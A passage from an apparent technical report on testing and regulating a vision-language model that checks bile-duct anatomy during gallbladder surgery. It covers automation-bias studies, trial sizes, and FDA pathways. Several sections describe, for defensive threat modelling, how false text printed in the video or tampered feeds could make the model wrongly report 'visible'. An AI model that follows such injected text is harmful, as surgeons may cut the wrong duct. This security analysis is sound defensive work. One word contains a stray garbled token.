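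The hazard analysis for the CVS checker assumed that a false "visible" persuades the surgeon in one-fifth of cases, which gave an estimate of 0.6 extra injuries per 1,000 operations. If the share were 29%, the estimate would be about 0.9. Nobody knows whether surgeons judging bile ducts behave like endoscopists judging Barrett's oesophagus, so the developer has to measure this share directly.

A study of polyps gave a more favourable result, with endoscopists partly able to tell good AI advice from bad. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify polyps in 504 videos, first without the AI's diagnosis and at least two weeks later with it. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.48, and wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. A doctor who is right 80% of the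 time without advice (odds of 4 to 1) would therefore be right about 93% of the time with correct advice and 68% with wrong advice.

In surgery, the evidence mostly shows how readily people adopt AI advice. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, asked 24 people to outline the sella, the bony area through which surgeons reach the pituitary gland, on six still pictures. They then overlaid the AI's outline and let the participants revise their own. Participants changed 76 of their 144 outlines, and the experts among them changed 14 of 36. Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*, write that more than half of the surgeons changed their minds, but the figure counts outlines, not people, and six of the 24 participants were medical students.

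The average overlap with the correct outline rose from 71% to 78%. But outlines got worse in 22% of the students' pictures and 17% of the experts'. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the study can't show how often surgeons would detect one.

For deliberately wrong advice, the best-known experiment comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the percentages of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

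| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of this gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers, because the comparison is not with unaided reading. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made participants rely more on the AI's suggestion. That matters in an operating room, where a surgeon may have only seconds to decide.

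None of these experiments used a VLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident sentences may be more persuasive than a coloured outline, but it identified no study that tested this directly. The nearest surgical evidence is a study of written case descriptions, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart cases, then saw an expert's answers. They changed 7.6% of their ratings from positive to negative and 2.6% from negative to positive, so they had been too generous more often than too harsh.

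A developer can test the CVS checker in a similar way. Surgeons watch a clip, record whether they would cut or keep dissecting, see the checker's output and decide again. The developer plants some false "visible" messages among the outputs. A second group decides twice without seeing any output, because people also change their minds when they look again. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency trauma decisions, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, which the researchers considered enough to measure over-reliance without destroying trust. They put the errors in borderline cases, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

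### Whether the surgeon's oversight is enough

Supporters of human oversight can point out that the software never touches the patient. The surgeon is watching the same operation, can feel the tissue and move the camera, and has the training to reject bad advice. Reverberi and colleagues found that doctors and AI together did better than either alone, which supports this view.

Surgeons can overlook an injury even when it is on the screen. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch clips of bowel surgery either unaltered or with organs highlighted by AI. Two clips showed an injury to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney.

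| Share of surgeons who recognised the injury | Unaltered video | AI highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| First ureter injury, at any point | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| First ureter injury, as it happened | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Second ureter injury, at any point | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| Second ureter injury, as it happened | 4.0% | 18.7% |

These injuries were hard to spot. The original team had found one only late in the operation and the other two days afterward, and the surgeons in the experiment couldn't touch anything or control the camera. Still, the result is a reason both to help surgeons and to doubt that they will reliably catch the system's mistakes. Highlighting did not significantly improve recognition of a pancreas injury in a third clip, and it did not increase false reports in two clips without injuries.

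Bile duct injuries are a particular problem for oversight. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 such injuries that identified a visual illusion as the main cause of 97% of them. A surgeon who already mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct has no reason to question the system when it wrongly answers "visible".

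Tampering makes oversight harder because it can remove the signs that advice is unreliable. In the Barrett's study, the AI's marking was stable in 82% of the changes that corrected an error, but in only 38% of the changes that introduced one. Some endoscopists may therefore have taken a flickering marking as a sign of uncertainty in the AI's output. An attack can instead produce a steady wrong answer. In the skin-cancer tests, repeated runs with false text often produced the same error.

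The display can also look normal, because an attacker may alter only the model's copy of the video. The surgeon can then detect the error only by judging the anatomy independently. That may work for heavy bleeding, but is least likely to work for ducts that are hard to identify. No published experiment appears to have measured how often surgeons reject tampered advice. Until one does, a safety case should count the surgeon as a partial control, with a failure rate measured for each task.

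### Workload, distraction and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after too many false ones. If serious bleeding occurs once in ten hours of surgery, a detector that catches all of it but gives one false alarm an hour will be right in only one of 11 alarms. A laboratory test in which half the clips show bleeding can't reproduce the experience of getting mostly false alarms. The developer should instead record how often and how quickly the surgeon looks for bleeding after an alarm, and compare the first week of use with the tenth.

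Workload should be measured separately. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, a study of AI in stomach surgery, used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. A questionnaire filled in after the operation can miss a two-second distraction at a bad moment. In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, the first live test of their outlining system, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore also recorded the operating room and counted the distractions and disruptions on the video.

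Their display shows how design can limit distraction. The AI draws outlines instead of filling structures with colour, and it draws them on a second monitor so the main picture stays unchanged. The surgeon turns the outlines on with a foot pedal. However, the surgeon has to look away from the main picture to see them. The pedal prevents unwanted alarms, but a surgeon who feels sure and doesn't press it gets no warning, and this may include surgeons experiencing a strong visual illusion.

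Timing and wording also affect how surgeons use the advice. Cosma and colleagues note that an accurate alert can still be useless if it appears after a dangerous movement has begun. They also advise against "green-light" messages that seem to authorise a cut, which is another reason to remove "visible" from the CVS checker's messages.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding doubtful advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but made clinicians miss more cases. A test of the checker should therefore record what surgeons do after a "cannot assess" result.

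The rest of the team sees the advice too. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that AI output could cause confusion about who is in charge. If an alarm sounds and the surgeon carries on, the assistant and the nurse need an agreed way to object.

Regular use of AI can also weaken unaided skill. According to *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, endoscopists used to working with AI found adenomas (potentially precancerous polyps) in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without it, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed. If surgeons lost skill in a similar way, falling back on the plain video would be less safe.

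### Four stages of clinical testing

Each stage of testing exposes patients to more risk and answers a question that the earlier ones can't:

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Accuracy, and how surgeons respond to planted errors | How they behave when responsible for a patient |
| Silent running | Accuracy, delays and crashes during real operations | Whether the advice changes what surgeons do |
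| Supervised first use | Whether a team can use the system, and obvious hazards | Benefit, or the rate of rare harms |
| Controlled trial | The effect on outcomes common enough to count | Rare injuries, unless the trial is enormous |

#### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the system processes live operations and the developer records its output without showing it to the surgical team. The test should include every eligible操作operation, since a developer who selects recordings may leave out the long, smoky or interrupted ones. Silent running also reveals faults that tests on clips can't, such as a computer that overheats in the fourth hour.

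Little experience with these systems has been published. Cosma and colleagues report that one system, SurgFlow, ran silently in three operations. Showing that the CVS checker meets its 2% limit would take about 500 operations.

Surgeons get no result when they press the pedal during silent running, and they may press it at different moments once the system starts to show results. The developer can also have the software analyse the video whenever a clip applier appears, and compare those results with the pedal presses. The protocol has to state in advance whether anyone will watch the output during the operation, and what that person should do if the system reports a sponge the team has missed.

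Silent running is also the safest way to test the system against attacks under realistic conditions. Testers can send an altered copy of the live video to a second, isolated copy of the system, so no wrong answer can reach the surgeon.

#### DECIDE-AI and IDEAL

Two frameworks guide the move to patients. IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) covers new surgical techniques and devices in general. Stage 0 is testing without patients. Stage 1 is the first use in a few patients, stage 2a refines the method in more patients, and stage 2b extends it to more surgeons and hospitals. Stage 3 compares it with standard care, usually in a randomised trial, and stage 4 monitors long-term use.

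DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the early live use of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe the exact version of the system, the users and their training, how users applied or rejected the advice, errors and harms, human factors such as usability, and any changes made during the study. According to Hudson and colleagues, both frameworks also stress involving everyone affected from early on and matching users' trust to what the system can do. Neither framework sets a minimum accuracy, so a team can follow both, report problems honestly, and still have an unsafe product.

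The live pituitary study by Khan and colleagues followed both frameworks. The team planned for six patients but enrolled eight, because the system failed to start before two operations on the same day. The system worked in the other six. The delay from camera to overlay was usually 50 to 100 milliseconds, though surgeons noticed a lag in one long operation. The team found no significant distraction and no AI-related complications.

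With no harm in six operations, the true harm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). The team retrained the model as new patients joined, so the six operations did not all test the same version. A small sample and a changing model are acceptable at stage 1, whose purpose is to find and fix problems.

In tests before the first operation, the model identified the sella well but detected only 14% of the area of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain. The team later enlarged the training set and added carotid outlines to the live display. A surgeon who got used to seeing these outlines might take a missing one to mean that no artery was there.

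### What live studies and trials have found

Cosma and colleagues searched for studies of AI in gallbladder removal up to 15 August 2026. Of 39 reports on models, 24 covered only internal tests on recorded data. Eight tested a model on data from other hospitals or a later period, six involved live operations, and one followed a system in routine use. None compared clinical outcomes after randomising patients or surgical teams to operations with or without AI, and none showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

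Other fields have progressed further. Pan describes RIDERS, a randomised trial in prostate surgery that projected a 3D model onto the surgeon's view. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* describes HYPE, a trial of a system that warns of low blood pressure before it occurs. The table includes these trials and the main live studies of surgical video.

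| Study | Design | Size | Result | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVS detector | Live, no comparison group | 40 planned operations | Detected the view in all 40; three surgeons agreed | Cosma and colleagues |
| Another CVS detector | Live, no comparison group | 40 planned operations | Right in 33 of 34 achieved views and all 6 others | Cosma and colleagues |
| Anatomical landmarks in gallbladder removal | Live, no comparison group | 10 and 20 operations | Surgeons could use the display live | Cosma and colleagues |
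| RIDERS | Randomised | 136 patients | Less cancer left at the edge of the preserved nerves | Pan |
| HYPE | Randomised | 60 patients | Low blood pressure fell to about a quarter, by depth and duration | *AI and machine learning approaches for patient safety* |

The results of the two CVS studies look impressive but provide little evidence about false reassurance. In the first, every view was adequate, so a program that always answered "achieved" would have done equally well. The second included six inadequate views. The system classified all six correctly, but this shows only that its specificity is at least 61%, at 95% confidence. Most of the operations were also planned, and these tend to involve less inflammation than emergencies.

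For live display of anatomy, the largest gains reported so far come from studies with weaker designs. In *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, hernia operations with AI highlighting were shorter than similar operations without it, and complications were no more common. But the researchers matched patients after the fact instead of randomising them, so surgeons may have used the AI in easier cases.

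RIDERS provides stronger evidence because it was randomised, but only 82 of its 136 patients completed 12 months of follow-up. Pan considers that too few patients to determine whether the guidance affects cancer recurrence or recovery of function.

A randomised trial of live guidance in gallbladder removal has begun. One task-specific model colours safe and unsafe areas, and another gives text feedback on the three criteria for the critical view of safety (CVS). The TrialX listing describes 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients, and the main outcome is whether the CVS is achieved. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives a total enrolment of 70 and planned completion in July 2026. No results appear to be public yet. If the 50 patients are split evenly, the trial can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in CVS achievement from 50% to 85%.

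AI polyp detection has the most evidence. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that in multiple randomised trials and meta-analyses, doctors using AI found more adenomas and missed fewer, especially very small ones. AI also led doctors to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. The review finds no long-term evidence that the extra detections reduce deaths from bowel cancer.

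AI may also help without displaying anything during the operation, which avoids the risk of a wrong message seconds before a cut. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted coaching between operations. According to Cosma and colleagues, the trial included 18 surgeons from ten hospitals, and the coaching improved both their performance scores and how often they achieved the CVS.

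None of these studies used a VLM. Hudson and colleagues still described VLM assistants as an aspiration in August 2026, and no published study appears to have shown a surgeon a VLM's advice during an operation. The trials show that some task-specific systems can change what doctors do, but not that a VLM, whose wording varies and which is sensitive to text in the picture, would do the same safely.

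### How large a trial has to be

The most convincing proof of benefit would be fewer bile duct injuries, but these are so rare that few trials could show it. For a two-group trial with 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of patients per group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the injury rate without AI and *p*₂ the rate with it. Suppose AI halves a rate of 0.3%, so *p*₁ is 0.003 and *p*₂ is 0.0015. Then

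*n* = 7.84 × 0.00448875 / 0.00000225 ≈ 15,600.

The trial would need about 31,200 patients in all, and the comparison would rest on roughly 47 injuries in one group and 23 in the other. A lower injury rate or a more modest benefit makes the numbers much worse:

| Injury rate without AI | Reduction with AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | One-half | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | One-half | 47,000 |
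| 0.3% | One-fifth | 117,000 |

These figures assume that the trial randomises individual patients, which is a problem for surgical advice because a surgeon may learn something from the AI in one operation and apply it in the next one without AI. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but requires more patients, because results within a hospital tend to be similar. If each hospital contributes 200 operations and the correlation between their results (*ρ*) is only 0.001, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2, known as the design effect. The trial then needs about 18,800 patients per group, from 94 hospitals in each.

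Even the smaller trial of 31,200 patients would take about two years with 50 hospitals that each do 300 operations a year. The provider of a commercial VLM might withdraw the tested version before the trial ended.

### What to measure instead of injuries

Researchers therefore use substitute outcomes, which occur more often and should be linked to the injury. For gallbladder surgery, the obvious candidate is whether the surgeon cuts before the CVS is complete. If this happens in 30% of operations without AI and 20% with it, the formula gives only 290 patients per group.

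The argument for this outcome is mainly mechanistic, since the three criteria exist to prevent surgeons from mistaking one duct for another. But the lack of a complete CVS poorly predicts injury in an individual patient. Cosma and colleagues cite a set of 431 videos in which 4.3% showed a complete CVS, while in large studies major injuries occurred in 0.15% to 0.36% of operations. If that set had a typical injury rate, more than 99% of the operations without a complete CVS ended without a major injury. A large improvement in the CVS could therefore prevent few injuries, or mainly improve operations that were already safe.

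Risky movements are another possible outcome to measure, with similar limits. Cosma and colleagues describe a comparison of 11 videos with bile duct injuries and 11 without. In the injury videos, surgeons more often used their instruments outside the area that an AI model marked as safe. But some movements inside that area also caused injuries, so staying within it doesn't guarantee safety.

Adenoma detection has better support, because observational studies have linked higher detection rates to fewer bowel cancers later. But the link may be weaker for the additional tiny polyps that AI helps detect.

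Substitute outcomes can also miss harm that the AI introduces. Suppose the CVS checker prompts many surgeons to dissect further but occasionally leads one to cut the wrong duct. The trial would look like a success because the share of complete views would rise. It should therefore have a second main outcome, the number of operations in which the checker wrongly reported "visible" before a cut. Surgeons who don't know which patients had AI should judge the views on video without the overlay. The model under test can't be used for this because it would repeat its own mistakes.

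Cosma and colleagues suggest combining this kind of blinded video review with hospital-level randomisation and links to patient registries. Researchers could then measure surgeons' behaviour within months and keep counting injuries through the registries for years.

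## Meet the regulators' requirements

A developer with good trial results still needs a regulator's permission to sell the system. US and EU law require manufacturers to protect connected medical devices against attack, but neither specifies how often a model must resist one. Most of the detailed expectations for AI are in documents with less legal force.

In the US, only statutes and formal regulations bind a company. Final guidance describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently interprets them, and a company may take another approach that complies with the law. The FDA publishes draft guidance for comment. It may publish a discussion paper earlier still, mainly to ask questions.

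### Why surgical video software is a medical device

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
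3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. The professional can review the basis for a recommendation independently and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

The critical view of safety (CVS) checker fails the first condition because it analyzes video from a laparoscope. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current final guidance from January, counts any "images acquired for a medical purpose" as medical images and counts identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis. The image condition is also part of the statute, so the FDA could not remove it by rewriting the guidance.

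The checker probably fails the fourth condition too. The FDA does not accept that a professional can review the basis of advice on "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision", because there is unlikely to be enough time. It also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. A surgeon who sees a result for ten seconds before clipping a duct is making such a decision. A bleeding alarm would have the same problem even if it used no video, since the guidance lists alarms for life-threatening conditions as examples of devices.

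The 2026 guidance allows some leniency for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the software must still meet the other conditions, including the one on images. Developers also can't avoid the rule by splitting the product so that a vision-language model (VLM) describes the video in words and a second program turns the words into advice. In the FDA's examples, software that summarises a radiologist's written findings can qualify for leniency, but software that also analyses the image to produce those findings remains a device.

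Software that fails the four conditions is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a device. A program that rates recorded operations purely for teaching might therefore fall outside the FDA's authority. If the same product also advised surgeons during operations, that function would still need authorisation.

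### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most class I devices need no review before sale. The others usually take one of three routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device, called a predicate, is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate |
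| De Novo | The device is new, with low or moderate risk and no predicate | General rules and any special rules for this type of device give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence, usually including clinical data, gives that assurance for this particular device |

Polyp detection shows how the first two routes connect. GI Genius went through De Novo, and Health Imaging reports that the FDA based its decision on a randomised Italian study. That decision created a new device type, so later products of the same type could go through 510(k). One of them was MAGENTIQ-COLO, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

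The binding regulation for this device type, 21 CFR 876.1520, requires clinical testing, tests of the algorithm alone and a usability assessment. Developers must also measure how much the device degrades the picture and delays the video. The regulation does not require them to test the detector on manipulated video.

The FDA has also cleared AI that acts during keyhole surgery. Medical Device Developments' *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system* describes ScoPilot, which moves the laparoscope in response to the surgeon's instruments. Neither ScoPilot nor a polyp detector would be an obvious predicate for the CVS checker, because a predicate must have the same intended use.

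The checker's most likely route is therefore De Novo, unless another company gets a CVS device authorised first. Even then, a VLM might not qualify for 510(k), because a device that uses different technology from the earlier one qualifies only if that technology does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A VLM raises the question of whether printed words can change its verdict, which a task-specific model normally does not. The FDA could require a PMA if it decided that special rules could not control the risk of a wrong "visible".

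The regulatory route is easier to decide for a product with a narrow intended use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warns that the agency may struggle to classify a generative device whose intended use is not well defined. A developer can ask the FDA about the route and the planned tests before submitting an application.

### Security duties for connected devices

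A CVS checker that sends video to a remote model is also a "cyber device" under section 524B of the same act. The term covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly, so a checker that runs on a local computer with a network or USB port would probably count too.

Section 524B is binding law. It requires the developer to:

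- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates, as soon as possible when a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

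The FDA can refuse applications that lack this information and has applied that policy since October 2023, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026*.

These duties suit ordinary software better than a VLM. The developer can patch a flaw in the program that decodes the video, but a model's tendency to follow printed text comes from its training, and there may be no patch for it. The bill of materials can name the model and its version without listing its training data.

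#### Why past frequency doesn't count

The FDA explains how to meet these duties in its final guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which it updated in June 2025 to cover section 524B. ISO 14971 relies on estimates of how probable a harm is, but the FDA considers this unworkable for attacks because nobody can calculate their likelihood from historical data or modelling. It tells developers to assess exploitability instead, which is how easily someone could use a weakness.

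A hospital group can't reliably predict attacks on the CVS checker from its past record, because attackers choose when to act. If attacks happened at random, like equipment failures, 10,000 operations without a known attack would give the group 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.03% (3/10,000). That limit might no longer hold once someone published a tool for altering the video. The record also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

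An exploitability assessment starts from the weakness. For false text on the video link, it might read:

| Question | Before safeguards | With an authenticated link |
|---|---|---|
| What access does the attacker need? | The hospital network | The endoscopy unit itself, or the secret key |
| What skill does it take? | Little, once inside: the attack is a printed sentence | More, to get into the unit or steal the key |
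| How reliably does it work? | Often, judging by the tests of Zhang and colleagues | Just as often, if the attacker gets that far |
| What harm could follow? | Bile duct injury | Bile duct injury |

The developer can count the authenticated link as a mitigation because it makes the attack harder to carry out, but still has to address the model's weakness, which the link does not fix. The developer cannot dismiss the whole row just because no hospital has reported such an attack.

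The guidance also recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. In the sample threat model for the CVS checker, an intruder could change the video but not the returned answer. That intruder is too weak by the FDA's standard, unless the developer has authenticated the answer as well.

The FDA recommends evidence from fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed input, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the tests, and the methods. The guidance sets no maximum rate of wrong answers for a model under attack.

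### The draft on AI-enabled devices

It is debatable whether a model's response to a false caption counts as a cybersecurity vulnerability in the traditional sense. Draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, largely settles the point by listing threats that are specific to AI. They include:

- data poisoning;
- model evasion, in which someone crafts an input that makes the model give a wrong answer;
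- model theft, and leaks of training data or patient data;
- hidden triggers and deliberately introduced bias;
- changes to the incoming data that make performance deteriorate.

False text in surgical video and adversarial perturbations are both forms of model evasion. The draft asks developers to explain why their security tests, such as fuzz and penetration tests, are appropriate to the model's particular risks. It does not specify which attacks to test or what success rate is acceptable, so a developer could report a weak test in the right format. A reviewer would have to notice that the testers had tried only one kind of text or had not known about the safeguards.

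Like all such documents, the draft creates no enforceable duty, as FDA states in its introduction. FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* lists no final version among the device guidance issued from October to December 2025. A developer should check whether one has appeared since, because it may differ from the draft. A September 2026 draft on surgical robots is also not binding, and the CVS checker's intended-use statement excludes robot-assisted operations.

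### The discussion paper on generative AI

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is the FDA's fullest account of how it might regulate VLMs. The agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

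Formal rules may be a long way off. In August, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA's device center had not yet proposed a policy specific to generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. A developer can use the FDA's new discussion paper to prepare for a meeting with the agency, but can't claim to comply with it.

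#### Two axes of risk

The paper places each software function on two axes. The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone's action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

The examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show why both axes matter. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below software that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

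Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. A line in the CVS checker's manual saying that "visible" is not permission to cut would therefore make little difference if surgeons treated that word as permission.

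The FDA has not classified a CVS advisor, so the following placements are a judgement:

| Function | Activity | Harm if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Displays "visible" just before clipping | Between informing and directing | Severe: the surgeon may cut the main bile duct |
| Displays "not confirmed" | Directing: the surgeon should look again | Usually limited: delay and further dissection |
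| Answers "Yes, it is safe to clip" | Directing | Severe |
| Locks the clip applier until the view is complete | Acting, with or without a surgeon's override | Potentially severe if it also blocks a clip needed to stop bleeding |

The CVS checker as a whole belongs near the top of the harm axis and towards the left of the activity axis. Removing the "visible" message would move it further down the harm axis than any disclaimer could.

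The users' specialist training should not count for much in the checker's favour. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking whether generalists need more protection than specialists, and the checker's users are qualified surgeons. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that even a purely informative function can carry significant risk if users can't judge whether its output is correct. A surgeon who has mistaken one duct for another is in exactly that situation.

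Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971, since less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. The comparison is useful, but activity is a crude proxy for probability. Two CVS checkers with the same display would have the same position on the axes even if one gave false reassurance ten times as often. A system's position could help the FDA decide how much evidence to request, but it can't replace that evidence. Covington adds that the paper doesn't link positions on the axes to classes I, II and III, or specify the evidence each position requires.

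#### Benchmarking the finished device

The paper proposes assessing generative devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, by testing their competence and then confirming it in practice. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA recognises the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual approach of testing a representative sample.

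The FDA would evaluate the final product "and not the foundation model standing alone". A high score for GPT or Gemini on a public medical test would therefore not show that a CVS checker built on it was safe, because the prompt, frame sampling, safeguards and display all affect the result.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the tests could cover, from knowledge of drug interactions to the conduct of systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Five are clearly relevant to the checker:

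| Element | What the FDA would examine | A matching test for the CVS checker |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within scope | Prompt injection, other adversarial prompts, drift into other tasks, needless refusals | Print false text on the video; count "cannot assess" on clear views |
| Calibration | False confidence and failure to defer to a clinician | Compare the model's scores with its errors, including on smoky and attacked clips |
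| Clinical knowledge | Performance of the intended task | Measure sensitivity and specificity for each criterion |
| Reliability | Repeated runs, reworded questions, a changed order of inputs | Run each clip several times and sample different frames |
| Subgroups | Differences between groups of users or patients | Report results separately by age, sex, hospital and anatomy |

The FDA thus considers prompt injection, but under a heading about scope. The other examples under that heading include emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually leave the intended topic. A developer could pass such a test by keeping the checker's question fixed, without ever trying a false caption inside the picture. Innolitics' summary of the ten elements doesn't include calculated pixel changes. The surgical tests should therefore specify which part of the input the attacker alters.

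It makes sense for the safety tests to count needless refusals, because a checker that always displayed "cannot assess" would resist every attack. The tests should also measure calibration, since models can stay confident when false text misleads them.

Developers would set their methods and pass marks before testing, and the experts who judge the answers would be independent of both the developer and the model's provider. The FDA would require the same independence of a language model used as a judge, so the checker's underlying VLM could not grade its own verdicts. Public test sets raise problems of leakage and poor representation, so one question in the paper is whether outside organisations could keep test data secret and run part of the assessment.

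Lenz points out that the pass marks should follow from the product's design requirements, but the paper doesn't discuss how to write those requirements for software whose answers vary. A developer could specify every test in advance and still set a limit that is too lax.

#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results would not be enough, because they can miss problems that arise when clinicians use the product. The FDA describes five ways to check it under realistic conditions:

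1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on inputs from real past patients. The CVS checker would process recorded operations.
2. Shadow deployment is the same as silent running.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients. This suits a chatbot better than a CVS checker, for which surgeons could use a simulator instead.
4. In clinician adjudication, experts judge the device's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing where the output came from.
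5. In a prospective study, clinicians use the device with patients under a plan fixed in advance, sometimes with randomisation.

The FDA does not propose a prospective study for every device, but a CVS developer should expect to need one because a wrong answer of "visible" could cause severe harm. The first four methods, as described here, would not show whether the advice changes what surgeons do during an operation.

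The choice of comparison matters just as much. Wilson Sonsini reports that the test may be of the human–AI team rather than the software alone, and that the FDA asks whether the comparison should be the care patients would otherwise receive. For the checker, this means comparing surgeons who use the software with surgeons who don't.

Matching the performance of a median clinician, another option in the paper, would be a poor standard for this product. Suppose a surgeon and the checker each misjudge 5% of views. If they misjudge the same 5%, the checker performs as well as the surgeon but prevents none of the surgeon's errors. The checker's value depends on being right when the surgeon is wrong, which an average score doesn't measure.

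#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper also discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, expert review of a sample of real cases, and checks for declining performance.

The strongest case for this trade comes from Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies and has argued for it since 2024. The company argues that a study before sale tests one model version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring after launch covers the patients and hospitals that use the product, and can detect failures that nobody predicted.

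This case is weaker for a CVS checker, because detecting the 0.6 extra injuries per 1,000 operations in the earlier hazard example would take about 57,000 patients per group. Fifty hospitals that each did 300 operations a year would need nearly four years to use the checker on that many patients. By then it would have caused about 34 extra injuries (57,000 × 0.0006).

Reviewers could measure the rate of false "visible" messages much sooner by watching the videos, but silent running can measure it before any surgeon has acted on a message. Monitoring is better suited to detecting what silent running can't, such as whether surgeons gradually stop making their own assessment. Monitoring is weak protection against attack, since a silent failure may leave no sign that reviewers would notice in their sample.

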